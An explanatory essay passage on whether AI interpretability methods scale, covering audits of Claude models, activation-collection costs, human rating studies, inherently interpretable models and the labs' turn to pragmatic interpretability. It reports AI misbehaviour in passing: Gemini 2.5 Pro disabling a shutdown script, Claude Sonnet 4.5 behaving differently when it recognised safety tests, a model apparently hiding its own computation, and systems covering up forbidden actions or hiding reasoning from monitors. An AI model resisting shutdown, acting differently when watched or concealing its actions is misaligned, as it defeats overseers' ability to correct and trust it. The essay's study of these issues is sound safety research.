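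Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA over the transcript. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and later went back to that answer. An attribution graph, which doesn't rely on the NLA, supported this. Dictionary entries for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem. The model's reply drew on both the tool's answer and its own, but more strongly on its own.

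The model's motive is less clear. The NLA's descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave the answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to mislead anyone. Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to what appears to be the same scenario and found "hiding" as the model called the tool, before any wrong result existed, and "secret" immediately after the result arrived. They attribute "hiding" to the instructions, which described tool calls as private. "Secret" might have the same source, or it might mean that concealment played a part before the model began its answer. Repeating the test without the line about hidden results would help distinguish these explanations.

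The same audit examined why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such conversations, the NLA's descriptions referred to the eventual language long before the reply began. In one, they mentioned Russian before the user had written "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". The researchers suspected that in some training examples, someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

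## What changes as models grow

Auditors traced Claude Opus 4.6's stray Russian replies to mistranslated training examples, although nobody can explain most of what that model does. Whether their method "scales" depends on which sense of the word is meant, and researchers use at least four. It can mean that a method runs on a large model and produces output at an affordable cost. It can mean that the method finds readable parts, which people can describe and then check by intervening on them. It can also mean that these parts account for most of the model's behaviour or internal activity, or that the method lets people predict what the model will do with inputs nobody has tried.

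A method that succeeds in one sense may fail in another. Sparse autoencoders run without trouble on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. OpenAI's bracket-counting circuit covers a tiny part of a small model, yet it predicted a mistake nobody had been looking for. The table gives the largest model on which researchers have tried each method and what it achieved there.

| Method | Largest model tried | What it achieved there |
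|---|---|---|
| Compact proofs | About 8,300 parameters | Guaranteed a minimum accuracy over all inputs to one task |
| Training with sparse weights | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Found readable parts and predicted a failure |
| Causal abstraction with rotations | Alpaca, 7 billion parameters | Found one or two variables and predicted swaps within one task |
| Linear probes | Llama 2, 70 billion | Read properties chosen in advance |
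| Patching heads and MLPs | Chinchilla, 70 billion | Found readable parts, but predictions weakened with new answer labels |
| Attribution graphs | Claude 3.5 Haiku, size undisclosed | Found readable steps for about a quarter of prompts |
| Jacobian lens | Open-weight model, 397 billion | Ran, with plausible but lightly checked readings |
| Natural language autoencoders | Claude Opus 4.6, size undisclosed | Gave readable descriptions, with some inventions |
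| Sparse autoencoders | Kimi K2 Thinking, 1 trillion | Found entries that steer the model |
| Labelled neurons | Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | Found readable parts, according to a preliminary report |

No method has yet covered most of a large language model with explanations that people can read.

### The cost of collecting activations

Whether a method can run depends mostly on the available chips and disk space. Kimi K3's residual stream has 7,168 numbers at each text position. At two bytes per number, saving it takes about 14 kilobytes per token after one layer and about 1.3 megabytes after all 93 layers, compared with over 400 gigabytes per token for the complete log. But training a dictionary for a model this large requires activations from billions of tokens, and saving every layer for 3 billion tokens would take about 4 petabytes. Saving neuron activations takes even more space, because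 the 16 experts that K3's router picks for a token have 49,152 neurons in each layer, nearly seven times as many numbers as the residual stream.

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* (February 2026) describes how the company collected activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier trillion-parameter model in the same family. Goodfire saved the residual stream after a single layer for 3 billion tokens, about half as much text as the English Wikipedia. After compression, the activations took up about 33 terabytes, or 11 kilobytes per token.

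Speed was the harder problem, because at 100 tokens per second the job would have taken about a year. Goodfire therefore modified SGLang, an open-source program for running large models efficiently. SGLang is fast partly because it packs tokens from unrelated texts into one batch and cuts long texts into pieces, so Goodfire had to record where each activation came from and reassemble the texts afterwards. Kimi K2 also runs on eight chips, each of which does part of every calculation. Goodfire copied the residual stream at the point where the chips merge their results, and a separate process moved the copies to disk so that saving them never delayed the model. The model only had to process existing text, which is much faster than writing new text because it can handle many tokens in parallel.

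With these changes, a group of eight chips processed 14,000 tokens per second, and ten such groups could finish the job in six hours. Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on the results and used entries from its dictionary to steer the model's written reasoning while the model was producing it. The method therefore runs on a trillion-parameter model and yields some usable entries. But the post doesn't report a reconstruction error, so it is unclear how much of even that one layer the dictionary covers.

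### A test with human raters

A larger model might be easier to read, because with more neurons its features have less need to share them, or harder, because it has learned more. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, using nine image models ranging in size from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million.

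The experiment tested 84 randomly chosen units from each model. In most of these models, a unit is a set of neurons that apply the same weights to different parts of the image. Online workers saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it very weakly, then had to say which of two new images would activate it more. Guessing would be right half the time. Thirty people judged each unit, and the experiment collected more than 130,000 responses.

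People were right about 80% of the time for all the models, and size made no practical difference. ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, the newest designs in the test, did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. Training on 400 million images instead of 1 million didn't raise the average either, although it may have made later layers more readable and earlier ones less readable.

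The 80% overstates how well people understood the units. In that version of the test, the two new images were among those in ImageNet that activated the unit most and least. Zimmermann and colleagues retested two models with slightly less extreme images, from around the 99th percentile of activations, and people did much worse. Workers who had learned about the units from computer-generated images instead of photographs did little better than guessing on this test. Descriptions of language-model neurons also work best for the strongest activations.

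The study's largest model is only 13 times the size of its smallest, and tiny by current standards. The test also assumes that each feature belongs to a single unit, so it would miss any feature that a model spreads over several units. Cammarata's experiments with InceptionV1 suggest the opposite, since his larger versions had more specific neurons. He varied the size of one design, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues compared published models that differ in many ways. The measurements on 23 language models don't settle the matter, because larger models used a smaller share of their neurons per token but a greater number of them.

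Tests like this one are too expensive to apply to every unit in a large model. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that rating all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. At the same price per unit, rating Kimi K3's 253 million neurons would cost about $900 million.

### Models built to be readable

Guide Labs, a company that sells language models designed to be interpretable, reports that its models become easier to understand as they grow. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explain how the company builds them. It first compiled a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used a program to label over a trillion tokens of text with them, passage by passage. It then inserted a concept module between the transformer's last layer and the step that scores the vocabulary. The module rewrites the final residual stream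 as

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a sum of directions for concepts from the library, u is a sum of directions for concepts that the model discovers for itself, and ε is whatever remains. Because a token's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, it splits exactly into the same three parts:

score of token y = W_y · k + W_y · u + W_y · ε

Training reduces three penalties in addition to the usual prediction error. The first is for mistakes in detecting the library's concepts. The labels show only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, so the module combines its estimates for the individual tokens (p1, p2 and so on) into the chance that the concept occurs at least once, 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)…. The second penalty trains u to represent what the library's concepts leave out, and the third discourages k and u from carrying the same information.

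The company then measured four things: how accurately the module detects the library's concepts, how well it keeps k and u apart, how much of each prediction passes through concepts rather than ε, and whether each concept's direction promotes words that fit its label. All four improved as training compute increased a thousandfold. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) fits each measure m with the formula

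m = e ± (A × P^(−α) + B × D^(−β))

where P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and e is the value that m approaches as both increase. This formula accounted for between 62% and 94% of the variation between models, compared with 49% to 75% for a formula based only on total compute. More parameters mainly helped the module detect concepts and keep k and u apart, while more data mainly improved the match between directions and labels.

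The company's largest model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters. Three of its measures were close to the predictions from much smaller models, and the separation of k and u was better than predicted. On standard benchmarks, it scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute.

These results do not show that ordinary models become easier to understand as they grow, because ordinary models have no concept module to measure. Two of the measures, for detecting concepts and for keeping k and u apart, are penalties that training reduces, calculated on new text. Larger models usually do better at whatever training rewards, so improvement on these two is not very surprising. The match between directions and labels is more interesting because no penalty targeted it directly. Guide Labs, which has a commercial interest in the result,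 attributes the trend to its training method and says that the measures test "the specific interface that the architecture was trained to provide".

Even in Steerling-8B, the exact breakdown covers only the last step. It can show that a concept raised a token's score, but not how the transformer produced the activations in which the module detected that concept. The concept module holds about 4% of the model's parameters, and the breakdown doesn't explain what the rest do.

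### Why detailed work still uses small models

Many of the circuits that researchers have mapped in most detail come from GPT-2 small or even smaller models. One reason is that outsiders can't record the activations of closed models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) attribute part of one Anthropic team's success to the fact that it was among the first to study the internals of new Claude models and had company data such as training transcripts.

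Large models are expensive to study, even for researchers who have access to them. Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to know why the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Analyzing the internals of such a large model was expensive, so they started by reading its written reasoning. This suggested that the model was confused, because it couldn't both finish its mathematics problems and allow the shutdown. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. They ended the investigation there, without examining the model's activations.

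Human time is also scarce, since even a trained person needs an hour or two to understand one attribution graph. In his introduction to an interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin writes that the field has grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers apply interpretability to immediate safety problems, and the same website's page *Reverse engineering* estimates that 100 to 200 try to work out networks' mechanisms. If 200 people each spent 2,000 hours a year reading attribution graphs, at 90 minutes per graph, they would cover about 270,000 prompts a year and have no time left to test their conclusions.

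Explanations of small models are also easier to check. Researchers can train a small model on a task whose possible algorithms they already know, such as modular addition, or build a known circuit into the model and see whether a method recovers that circuit. Nobody knows the correct explanation of a large model, so researchers can instead give one a hidden trait for others to find, as in Anthropic's experiment with the invented biases of reward models. Success shows that a method can find that trait, but not that its account of the rest of the model is right.

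Findings from small models may not carry over to larger ones. Nanda, Engels and colleagues think toy models and GPT-2 small differ so much from leading models that researchers can too easily end up studying their quirks. Some abilities, such as Chinchilla's skill at multiple-choice questions, don't appear in small models.

### Handing the work to AI agents

If human time is the main limit, AI agents could do much of the work, as they already did in Goodfire's neuron study and Anthropic's test of natural language autoencoders.

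Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, compared agents with people on a related task, correcting bad behaviour through further training. The agents, built with Claude Opus 4.8, worked one at a time on ten problems, such as deception and sycophancy. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and used benchmark scores to improve the method. Their best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve their results.

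These agents had a great advantage because they could use a benchmark to measure whether each method had worked. Chen and colleagues chose the task partly for this reason, and they cite a warning that automated research can be dangerous where flawed human judgement would let mistakes through. Much of interpretability is harder to judge. An agent can easily test whether a neuron's description predicts its activations, but no comparable score measures whether thousands of descriptions together correctly explain what a model did.

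People could check a random sample of about 10,000 of the agents' labels, which would be enough to estimate the share of wrong ones to within one percentage point, however many neurons the model had. But Kimi K3 has about 500 million neuron poles, so even a 1% error rate would mean about 5 million wrong labels. If only a few of these mattered for safety, the sample would almost certainly miss them. Agents can greatly increase the number of parts described and tested, but they can't yet show that a whole explanation is right.

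### Google DeepMind and Anthropic change course

Barez and colleagues warn that the "interpretability gap", the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, may widen as models grow. Two leading company teams have responded by no longer treating full understanding as their main goal.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now starts with a problem that matters for the safety of powerful AI, finds a related "proxy task" that researchers can test on today's models, and tries the simplest methods first. Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain that progress towards the earlier goal had been disappointing, both in their own team and elsewhere. Dictionaries leave a significant error that shows no sign of going away. Backup components like those in GPT-2 small make interventions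 hard to interpret. Models increasingly reason at length and use tools, so explaining their behaviour means following a long series of forward passes with random choices in between. The team also saw no sign that inherently interpretable models would become cheap enough for the most capable systems. Steerling-8B is some evidence against this, though it is far smaller than those systems.

The main example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) is a success at Anthropic that needed very little understanding. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared never to misbehave in the company's existing safety tests because it had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers recorded its activations on two prompts, one about being in a test and the other about talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference from the model's activations during the safety tests, it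 misbehaved about 8% of the time. Dictionary entries did no better. Nanda says that the pursuit of near-complete understanding had been useless here.

The team also criticises its own work on sparse autoencoders. In the first half of 2024, it concentrated on reducing their reconstruction error without knowing how low the error needed to be or what lowering it would make possible. Nanda says the team learned far more from practical tasks, such as the comparison in which linear probes outperformed the autoencoders' dictionaries.

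In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar shift at Anthropic on 3 December. The team's main long-term aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year, it has turned to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to detect misaligned behaviour that models don't reveal in writing and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also does basic research on how models think and how their training generalises.

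Models' written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

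This weakens part of DeepMind's advice from a year earlier. Reading Gemini's written reasoning was enough to explain why it resisted shutdown, but this will work less often if models leave more of their reasoning unwritten. Internal methods would then be more valuable, but complete explanations would not necessarily be, since a probe can detect signs of a problem without anyone knowing how the model works.

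### The case for full understanding

According to Wiblin, Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability is "probably dead". The DeepMind post takes a milder position, describing full reverse-engineering as one bet among several and saying it might still succeed with more time and investment.

Partial methods can't show that something is absent. For example, a probe may fail to detect deception that is present. Ruling out a dangerous mechanism would require an explanation that covers most of the model, which is the best reason to keep working toward one.

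Very rare failures pose a similar problem, because ordinary testing may never produce one. ARC hopes to use the structure it records during training to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, then train the model to lower that estimate. In principle, this could work even if nobody had ever seen the model fail, but ARC's methods are far from handling trained networks of any size.

A forum post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that practical tests select for the wrong work. Interpretability researchers do the extra work of looking inside a model, but their results are judged against those of methods that skip this step. Work that scores well therefore survives, whether or not it improves anyone's understanding. The post adds that natural language autoencoders fail on both practical performance and understanding, because nobody can trace which part of an activation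 led to a description, and the description may be invented. This is too harsh, given that editing the descriptions changed Claude Opus 4.6's behaviour in the expected direction. But the concern about selection is reasonable. Working out how a small network adds on a circle didn't improve any safety benchmark, yet it remains one of the most complete explanations of a trained network.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They acknowledge that a proxy task can mislead, as when a lie detector learns to recognise only open admissions such as "I should lie now". They also accept understanding as a goal if researchers use it to make a prediction that could turn out wrong. The remaining disagreement is largely about time. The DeepMind team wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and particularly values results within two to five. People who expect powerful AI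 to take longer, or who think safety will require guarantees as well as monitors, have more reason to keep working on complete explanations.
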